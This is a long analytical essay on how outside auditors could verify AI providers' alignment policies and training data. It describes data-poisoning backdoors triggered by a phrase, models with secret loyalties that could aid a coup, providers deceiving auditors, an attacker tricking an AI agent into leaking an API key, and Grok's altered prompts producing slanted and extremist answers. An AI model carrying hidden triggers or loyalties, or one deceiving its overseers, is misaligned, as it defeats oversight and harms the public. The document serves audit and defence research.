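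Meta, Facebook's parent company, also runs a searchable public archive of advertisements. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 Reuters investigation into how the company used it in Japan, where regulators were looking for fraudulent adverts. Meta worked out which keywords and celebrity names the regulators were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what came up. This made the archive look cleaner than the platform was, and it cost much less than checking every advertiser. Meta could do this because it could see the regulators' searches. An AI company that logs an auditor's prompts could similarly fix only its answers to those prompts. This is a good argument for letting the auditor switch the logs off, which EU rules allow the Commission to require.

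Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has since given researchers a legal right to request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator decides whether the researchers qualify, considering their independence from commercial interests, their funding and their ability to keep the data secure. The platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but must then propose another way to supply the data. The procedure for these requests took effect in October 2025.

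This removes the company's power to choose who studies it, which was the main weakness of the voluntary projects. But a legal right to data doesn't guarantee that researchers will get the data. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 European Commission case in which access never came. In December of that year, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The law also can't guarantee that the data are complete. Facebook's dataset would have had the same faults even if researchers had had a legal right to it.

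No similar rule covers AI models in general. A researcher might be able to use Article 40 to study Grok's answers within X, if the research concerned a risk such as the effect on public debate. It would be much harder to argue that Article 40 also covers Grok's refusal data.

### Auditors and bank examiners

Financial auditors already have the kind of access that AI auditors are asking for. They can read a company's accounts, contracts and internal records, and question its staff. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, had this access to the American energy company Enron but still approved accounts that hid large debts in the years before Enron collapsed in 2001.

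In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting and other work, which gave the firm a strong reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. They also cite research showing that such incentives push financial auditors towards conclusions that suit management. When investigators began looking into Enron, Andersen's staff shredded documents related to the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had largely ceased to exist.

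Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, and made them change the partner in charge at least every five years. It took the hiring of the auditor away from management and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can ban them. The audited company still pays for the audit. (How AI audits should be funded is a question for the next section.)

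Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB to act as an "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. None of the American laws on AI audits goes this far. Illinois and California set some rules for auditors, but neither state will routinely inspect auditors' files to check the quality of their work. If an AI auditor missed a hidden rule through carelessness or reluctance to offend a client, probably nobody else would discover the failure.

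Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In the United States, these examiners examine the bank all year, often from its offices. They have a legal right to see its records, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. The bank can't choose them or end their access.

Anthropic's evaluators have very few of the powers that bank examiners have. One of them, METR, works under a contract with the company and can't order it to do anything. But METR can publish its findings, which is one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are confidential by law.

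Resident examiners miss things even with their stronger powers. Staff at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, worked there throughout. The agency's 2017 review of its own performance found that its examiners had known by early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees cheating on sales targets, and had raised them with a senior executive. But it found no sign that they had investigated the cause. The scandal became public only years later. More access would hardly have helped, because the examiners already had the most important evidence.

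### What made inspection work

The inspectors who caught serious problems could usually compare two versions of the same thing before the company could make them agree. The West Virginia researchers compared road measurements with laboratory results, and the academic who found Facebook's error compared a public report with a private dataset. HCSEC learned most about Huawei when it tried to rebuild products and compare them with the ones on sale. An auditor of alignment policy could compare the published rules, the annotators' instructions and the model's answers to ordinary users. A provider that wanted to hide a rule would have to remove it from all three.

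Companies explained discrepancies when somebody could withhold something they needed. Volkswagen confessed when it couldn't get its next cars certified, and Huawei fixed specific flaws that the NCSC told it to fix. Social Science One's academics could only complain about the delays, and most AI evaluators are in the same position. Of the arrangements now in force, only the European Commission's power to fine a provider or keep a model off the EU market comes close to the power to refuse Volkswagen its certificates.

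Good inspection also took a long time. HCSEC needed years to find out why it couldn't match source code to products. It was able to because its staff stayed, built their own tools and returned to the same products at least every two years on average. Three people with six days at OpenAI could not have done comparable work. Four months is better, but may not be long enough to learn how a company's data and models are connected.

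Publishing the findings seems to have been less dangerous than companies usually suggest. The Oversight Board's reports described Huawei's weaknesses in detail, and the board repeatedly decided that they needed no confidential annex. HCSEC sent the exact vulnerabilities privately to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei, though in rare cases it gave Huawei the details only after the UK had protected itself. AI auditors could likewise publish what kind of rule they found and whom it affects, while keeping private the details that would help an attacker.

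The inspectors also had standards to check against. Emissions have a legal limit, accounts have to follow accounting rules, and Huawei was failing to follow its own secure coding guidelines. An auditor who finds the massacre rule has no such standard to apply, but can still establish that the rule exists and that the company didn't disclose it. Volkswagen's case would have been serious on those grounds too, because its applications left out a device it had a duty to describe.

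## Why do companies withhold this material, and can their reasons be met?

Companies have good reasons to withhold training data and model internals. A rival could copy them, a thief could sell them, and authors could sue over what the data contain. But a company can reduce most of these risks by controlling how an auditor sees the material, and several ways of doing this have been tried, at least on a small scale. Finding enough qualified auditors and keeping them independent of the companies they audit is proving harder.

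### Trade secrets

An auditor and a competitor often want the same files. Records of a company's training runs would show an auditor what the company taught its model and save a rival months of expensive experiments. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with past dealings with the companies, who said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

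Companies therefore publish very little. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google describes its post-training data as "vetted instruction tuning data" along with human preference and tool-use data, a description that would fit almost any modern chatbot. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored Google zero on disclosing how it acquires data.

Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators working in their offices will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports two measures under discussion. Company employees would watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one company couldn't work at another at the same time. Both measures would make audits worse, because an engineer is less likely to mention an embarrassing rule while a colleague is watching, and tying each evaluator to one company shrinks an already small pool.

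The companies' own staff are a bigger leak risk than outside evaluators. Engineers often move between the leading AI companies, and California, where several of them are based, doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Six evaluators add little to that risk, although an evaluator who visits several companies could carry secrets to more competitors than a departing engineer could.

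Auditors can also protect secrets themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

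These rules limit what the public learns, because METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on a company. An auditor of alignment policy working under similar rules would need an explicit right to publish the audit's findings.

How much a company stands to lose from disclosure depends on the material. The rule about the massacre in the earlier example is worth nothing to a competitor, but preference ratings cost a lot to collect and a competitor could train on them. A company could let auditors search the ratings but not copy them.

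### Theft

A company can't recall stolen weights. Whoever has a copy can run the model indefinitely and use a little fine-tuning to remove its safeguards.

Trusted outsiders have leaked models before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. A year later the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither model was as valuable or as dangerous as today's best models.

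Protecting weights against a determined government is much harder than preventing leaks like these. A report by the research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for weights. According to the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the top two are meant to withstand highly sophisticated attackers such as nation-states. A nonprofit auditor is unlikely to reach either level.

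METR's experience shows that attackers target auditors. METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers ran AI agents through a web app on a personal cloud server. The app, largely written by AI, had a flaw that switched off the login check. An attacker got an agent to reveal the key to METR's account with an AI company, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models, and the company had given METR the credits for free.

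In May a different group probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. METR had heard that these attackers wanted money and might be looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database containing some outputs from sensitive models open to a cleverly written query. METR found no sign that the attackers had reached those outputs. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

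Auditors can do most of their work on the company's servers without their own copy of the weights, which is the best answer to the fear of theft. Some risk remains because an access key to a model without safeguards is also worth stealing, but the company can cancel a key.

For work that requires the weights, *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes copying the secure rooms used in the intelligence, nuclear and aerospace industries. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings before they enter. The rooms block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search the rooms for hidden devices. An auditor could study the weights there and leave with only notes and results.

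Company-owned laptops, which Anthropic has given METR's evaluators, are a cheaper version of the same idea. The company can block copying and keep its files on its own systems, but it can usually also see what the evaluator opens. Meta cleaned up its advertising archive by watching what Japanese regulators searched for, and an AI company could use an auditor's search history in a similar way unless the contract forbids it.

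### Copyright

Letting an outsider read the training data can help someone sue the company. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. After a settlement of that size, any company's lawyers will be nervous about an auditor who could have to testify.

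This explains why companies keep their data secret, but does little to justify the secrecy. If a company used books illegally, secrecy protects the company at the authors' expense. The concern is more reasonable where the law is unsettled and the company believes it did nothing wrong.

Lawsuits have also shown that outsiders can inspect training data under controlled conditions. In 2024, a protocol in a federal court case in California gave authors suing OpenAI the right to examine its training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The authors' representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and cameras outside the room. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

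A separate case brought by the *New York Times* and other newspapers went less smoothly. OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and the newspapers' experts spent more than 150 hours searching the data on them. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of this material but not the folder structure and file names, which the newspapers needed to trace how OpenAI had used their articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied erasing evidence and blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested.

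An auditor could avoid this by keeping a sealed copy of the search results somewhere the company can't alter it. Unlike an alignment auditor, the newspapers also knew exactly which articles to look for and had a judge to settle disputes.

A confidentiality agreement stops an auditor from volunteering what the data contain, but it can't override a court order to testify. Legislators could offer stronger protection by barring the use of audit material in copyright cases. Authors would fairly object if this made it harder to prove their claims, so the law would have to still let them get the same evidence directly from the company.

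### Personal data

Text from the web contains people's names, addresses and medical histories. Alignment data can be even more sensitive if the company trains on its users' conversations, in which people discuss their marriages and health. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output text from its training data, including real people's contact details, by having it repeat a single word over and over. European data protection law treats showing such records to an auditor as a separate use of personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for it.

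An auditor who needs only counts usually doesn't need to identify anyone in the data. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot, outside AI auditing, in which researchers could request counts and averages from sensitive data without seeing the records. A sealed computing environment added up the figures from each site. The system then added a small random number to every result and hid any result below five.

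The random numbers provide differential privacy, which limits how much an answer can reveal about one person. The limit depends on a setting called ε (epsilon), which was 1 in the pilot. Adding or removing one person's record could change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^1, or about 2.7. For a simple count, this level of privacy requires an average error of only about one.

Suppose an auditor asks how many refusal examples mention the massacre, and the true number is 50. The system might answer 49 or 52, which is accurate enough to show that the company trained its model to refuse questions about the massacre. Each further question weakens the protection because the ε values add up, so the company would have to limit how many the auditor can ask.

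The method doesn't help an auditor who needs to read examples to form a suspicion. Software could remove names and contact details before the auditor reads the examples, but it will miss some, and a person's story can identify them even without a name. Anthropic avoids the problem by not giving METR any customer data.

### Safeguards that attackers could study

The danger that attackers would use published details to get past a filter is real, and companies employ people to try such attacks first.

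Confidential disclosure can make the filters stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute has a team that works with AI companies to find weaknesses in their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that this work has involved "deep system access". Anthropic says it gave the institute and its American counterpart details of how its safeguards work, along with detailed content policies that included specific prohibited requests. It found that this helped the testers focus their search on promising areas.

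This account comes from Anthropic, and the testers were looking for ways to make the model help with dangerous tasks. Still, it is some of the best available evidence that auditors do better when they can read the rules. It also undermines the claim that a company's rulebook is too dangerous to show anyone, since Anthropic showed much of its own to two governments.

### How can two sides keep their secrets?

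Secure rooms are slow and expensive, and they don't protect the auditor's secrets from the company. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine audits will need technical systems that work at scale, with less bureaucracy. One candidate is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. The enclave can produce a signed record of the software it is running, so both sides can check that software before they send anything in.

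OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. The company puts its model on its own server, and the auditor does the same with the test questions. Each also supplies a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher writes the test using the fake versions, and submits the code with rules on who may see the results.
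3. Both sides read the code, check the enclave's signed record and approve the test.
4. The real model and the real questions travel to the enclave in encrypted form. The test runs there, and the results go only to the people named in the rules.
5. The enclave shuts down and deletes everything else.

In place of secret material, the pilot used GPT-2, which OpenAI had made public years earlier, and tested it on five rows from a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, and all but 71 seconds went to agreeing on what to run. At that rate, an auditor who wanted to try a hundred analyses would need about 47 hours of meetings. Trask and colleagues say this approval process is the main thing to shorten.

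In August 2026 Google announced that it had used the method with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives more detail. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished questions from the nonprofit MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own. Google couldn't see the model's answers to either set of questions.

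This would be very useful to someone auditing for a rule about the massacre, because the auditor could ask about the killings in fifty ways without leaving the company a record of the questions that it could use to adjust the model's answers. But these were black-box tests, so the evaluators learned nothing about how Google had trained the model.

The same procedure could probably search alignment data. The auditor would supply a list of words, the company would supply its refusal examples, and both would approve a short program that counts how many examples contain each word. The auditor would receive only the counts, and the company wouldn't learn which words were on the list. Neither pilot tried this, though it looks technically simpler than running a large model in an enclave.

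Enclaves still have weaknesses. Everyone has to trust the chip maker and whoever checks the signed record, which in 2024 meant Nvidia and Microsoft. The 2026 tests ran on Google's own cloud, so a sceptic would want someone else to do the checking. The largest models need many chips, and the timing of the signals between them could leak information about the model. The researcher in the 2024 pilot could also see the model's whole architecture, which Anthropic won't show even to METR.

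The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### Too few people, too many documents

In 2023, Thornton, Schuett and colleagues told the US government that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models (*Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*). Both the field and the work have grown since then. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). By that standard, the six METR employees at Anthropic are very few, and even Huawei's inspection centre, which examined telecoms equipment for one country, had 38 staff.

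The people who could do this work can usually earn much more at an AI company. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, describes competing directly with the companies for staff and names hiring as the main limit on METR's research. Fundraising was part of the difficulty, but METR has since raised far more money. On 14 August 2026, it announced commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says it hired researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. So at least one auditor can now afford to grow, but more funding won't quickly increase the number of people who know how frontier models are trained.

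An audit of alignment policy could also draw on people outside machine learning. A historian or a native speaker is better suited than a machine-learning researcher to review an annotator guideline about a massacre. One engineer who can search the data could support several such reviewers.

The volume of material would still be a problem. At one example a minute, a person could read 3,000 refusals in 50 hours, but a million examples would take more than eight working years. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they "can't get anything done". He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can tell them which files matter.

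It also helps if the files are complete. Reuters reported that when METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, they got a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They could spot the gaps because they had spent the earlier visits learning what the files should contain.

But auditors who spend a long time with employees may become too friendly with them. Chiodo describes auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors after a set period. But rotation loses expertise that can be slow to build. Huawei's inspectors needed years to understand its software. One compromise would be to replace part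 of the team each year, so that some assessors always know the company's systems.

### Is it enough to refuse the company's money?

Some evaluators charge AI companies for their work. One example is Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Its *Support us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Publishing the list at least lets readers judge the conflict of interest for themselves.

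METR accepts no payment for assessing the risks of frontier models, but it does take free access and computing credits from the companies. The theft in March gives some idea of what these are worth. METR's listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. Barnes has said that METR is also open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they are not senior decision-makers and supply less than half of its funding.

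Refusing a company's money removes one source of pressure on evaluators to go easy on it, but leaves a bigger one, which is that they depend on the company for access. To their credit, METR and Redwood disclosed that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on OpenAI's agents. They stood by their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

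Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

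Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, should recruit the first members and provide the first money. The weakness is that membership would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessor could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would prevent that. American banks already pay such a levy to fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and public companies pay one to fund the accounting board that Congress created after Enron.

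### Letting someone else choose the auditor

A randomised experiment on industrial pollution suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan and the state regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors then repeated some of the measurements to check them.

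The economists reported in 2013 that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and that the factories began to pollute less. Since the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. AI auditors also have no equivalent of a smokestack reading that a second inspector can easily repeat.

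The closest substitute is to have several auditors evaluate the same company independently and then to compare their findings, as Thornton and colleagues suggested. If one team reported a rule about the massacre and another, with the same access, did not, the second team would have to explain why. Thornton and colleagues also argued that a third party should help decide who audits a company, what the audit covers and what gets published, rather than leaving these decisions to the company alone.

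No AI company appears to have let an outside body assign its auditor in this way. The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts comes closest.

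## What if the provider deceives the auditor?

Even an auditor chosen and paid by someone other than the provider works mostly from what the provider hands over, so a dishonest provider could deceive the auditor in three ways. It could leave something out, such as the refusal examples about the massacre mentioned earlier. It could supply false documents, such as annotator guidelines that no annotator ever received. Or it could show the auditor a different model from the one its customers use.

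An omission is the hardest deception to notice, because everything the auditor sees may be true. A false document is riskier for the provider, since it can contradict training records, what annotators remember or the model's own answers. If the provider swaps in a different model, the auditor's tests and conclusions may be sound but apply to the wrong system.

Inspectors couldn't match Huawei's source code to its products because its engineering was disorderly, so a mismatch doesn't prove deceit. Auditors need checks that work on careless providers as well as dishonest ones. Brundage and colleagues expect to rule out serious deception only at AAL-4, their highest level of assurance, which they say is not yet feasible.

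### Grok's changing instructions

xAI's Grok is a well-documented case of a provider changing a model's political answers. Ball and Hackemann cite it as evidence that companies, as well as states, use alignment methods to promote an agenda. The case didn't involve an audit, but it shows what an auditor would have been up against.

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15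 a.m. on 14 May. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change.

Musk announced other changes himself. When Grok told a user that misinformation and disinformation were the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning" (WBUR, 2025). Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the complaints that followed.

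Over 16 hours beginning late on 7 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a code update had accidentally restored instructions it no longer used, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so the gap may have been an oversight. Still, within two months of xAI's promise to publish every change, the public record was missing an instruction that had shaped the live product.

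The *New York Times* measured the effect of the changes to Grok's prompt by asking the model 41 political questions under successive versions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. An auditor who tested only the business version would have missed the slant, even if both versions ran on the same weights.

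The system prompt didn't explain all of Grok's behavior. Grok 4, released that month, kept referring to Musk's views on contentious subjects. xAI told it to stop and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025)). Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025)).

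The table sets out what auditors with different kinds of access could probably have learned.

| Access | What the auditor could have seen | What would have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, repeated daily | Shifts in the answers, within a day or so | Who changed Grok, and how |
| Published prompts | The instructions on media bias and politically incorrect claims | The old instructions that returned on 7 July |
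| Live prompts, code changes and staff | Each instruction in force, who added it and who approved it | Tendencies that came from training |
| Weights and training data | Whether the habit of consulting Musk's views came from training | Any change to the prompt |

An auditor would have needed access to the live records and the staff to test xAI's claims that individual employees were to blame in February and May. Weights, the material companies guard most closely, would have been nearly useless for most of these incidents. As an easy remedy, Willison suggested updating the public copy of the prompt automatically whenever xAI deployed a new one.

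### Models loyal to their makers

Users could easily see that Grok was deferring to its owner, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of models with "secret loyalties", which behave normally in tests and everyday use but serve one person or a small group when it matters. The paper argues that such models could help a few people seize power by replacing the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation past coups needed. A secretly loyal model that helped build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

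This is a warning about more capable systems, and there seems to be no public evidence that any commercial model has a secret loyalty. But researchers have already planted milder secret loyalties in models for experiments. Some AuditBench models, for example, subtly favoured Russia's interests.

Davidson and colleagues want auditors to check models for secret loyalties, as one of several defences. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI tests whether models undermine their developer, so it could miss a secret loyalty to the developer's chief executive, just as it could miss the massacre rule.

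It also matters who planted the loyalty. The company has good reason to help the auditor find it if an engineer acted alone. But if the chief executive ordered it, the person responsible may also control the auditor's access. The auditor would then need a way to hear from employees in confidence, which OpenAI's terms with Apollo don't provide.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a provider can plant some kinds of behaviour that no practical inspection of the finished model can find. Auditors therefore also need to know how the provider made the model, starting with the data.

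### How much of the data would an auditor have to read?

Planting a behaviour may take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The training data included a few documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked on every model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

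Suppose 250 harmful documents lie among a billion, and an auditor reads a random sample of n documents. The chance that the sample contains at least one harmful document is about

1 − e^(−250n / 1,000,000,000).

For a sample of one million documents, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. To have a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 12 million documents. Reading them at one a minute would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work.

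The auditor must also recognise a harmful document when they read it. The harmful documents in the experiment would be easy to spot because each contained hundreds of random word fragments. An article that flatters a politician would be harder to spot because it looks like many others on the web. If readers recognised only one harmful document in ten, they would need a sample of about 120 million documents for the same 95% chance. Software could scan all billion documents, but someone would have to specify what it should look for.

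The figure of 250 comes from narrow conditions. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex ones need more examples. They didn't test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also didn't test a training set of a billion documents. Their largest model was trained on about 155 million, assuming the clean documents were as long as the harmful ones.

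However, they considered an outsider who slips documents into someone else's training data. A provider that wanted to give its own model a hidden loyalty would control all the training and could use as many examples as it liked.

Sampling works much better on alignment data, because the datasets are far smaller. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of harmful examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. If 250 of 100,000 examples were harmful, an auditor who read 1,200 at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading them would take 20 hours at one example a minute. This estimate assumes that the provider has handed over the whole dataset, and the auditor would still miss the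 kind of trait that passed between models through plain numbers in the subliminal learning experiments.

### Fixing the record before training

A provider can commit to its data without showing it to anyone. It runs each document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and deposits the fingerprints with the auditor before training starts. Changing a single letter changes the fingerprint, so the provider can't later swap a document unnoticed.

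Hashing takes almost no compute compared with training, and it works for a dataset of any size. The same method would work for written policies. If the provider deposited a hash of its annotator guidelines each time it changed them, the auditor could detect a cleaner version written for the audit.

But a commitment shows only that the provider had this file on this date. It doesn't show that the provider trained on the file, or that it used no other data. To detect pages that a filter removed beforehand, an auditor would need the provider to commit to the text both before and after filtering. The auditor could then compare the two sets and see whether the filter had removed the pages about the massacre.

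*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a model was trained on the data its provider disclosed. The provider gives the auditor its data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor can then run three main tests.

The first uses the fingerprints. A number called a seed determines both the random weights that training starts from and the random order of the documents. Choi and colleagues propose that the provider calculate this seed from the fingerprints of all the documents. If the provider later named a different dataset, the seed would be different, and the order of the documents would no longer match the checkpoints.

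The second relies on the model's short-term memory. Just after training on a document, a model predicts that document unusually well, and the effect then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorisation = average loss on documents kept out of training − loss on this document,

where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts a text. If the provider really used a document at the stage it claims, memorisation should jump at the next checkpoint.

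For the third test, the auditor repeats a short stretch of the training and compares the result with the provider's checkpoint. This is the most reliable of the three tests, but it takes the most compute, so the auditor can repeat only a few stretches.

The first two tests require about 1.3% of the computing used for training, if the auditor checks 1% of the documents. Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on open models with up to 1 billion. The memory test was good at detecting data that the provider claimed to have used but hadn't. That could help in the massacre case, because a provider hiding a pre-training filter might claim that the missing pages had been in the data. The test is less certain to work on a few dozen pages, because Choi and colleagues designed it to catch larger differences.

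Undeclared data are harder to find. The memory test can't detect them, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. In the experiments, repeating part of the training exposed fairly small additions, but the auditor has to repeat the right part. This method can't reliably find the few documents that might plant a backdoor. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model produces them. This is a serious gap, because providers do much of their alignment training with reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee and call their tests a first proposal.

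### Checking which model is running

An auditor can more easily confirm that customers are using the model it inspected than confirm how the provider trained that model. The auditor fingerprints the weights it inspects. A suitable chip in the provider's servers then fingerprints the weights it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If the two fingerprints match, the servers are running the audited weights. This technique, called hardware attestation, also produces the signed records of the secure enclaves described earlier.

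The Grok case shows that the fingerprint would have to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights, and that the provider would have to renew it continually. The method takes only modest extra computing, but the provider needs servers with the right chips, and everyone has to trust the chip maker. Godinot and colleagues think these requirements rule the method out for many regulators. The most advanced model in the enclave trials was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose size Google hasn't disclosed. The trials didn't check what customers were getting.

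Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove a statement about secret material without revealing the material. For example, a provider could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove that a particular answer came from those weights. The auditor needs to trust only the cryptography, not the chip maker, but the provider has to cooperate and do a great deal of extra computing.

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) took under 15 minutes to prove that a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters was computed correctly. That is far too slow to do for every customer's question, but feasible for spot checks.

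Proving how a provider trained a model is much harder. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 took 18,000 steps to train. At 15 minutes each, proving those steps would take more than six months. The actual time would be far longer because GPT-2 is about 12 times as large as the image model and each of its steps covers much more data.

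### Hiding the auditor's questions

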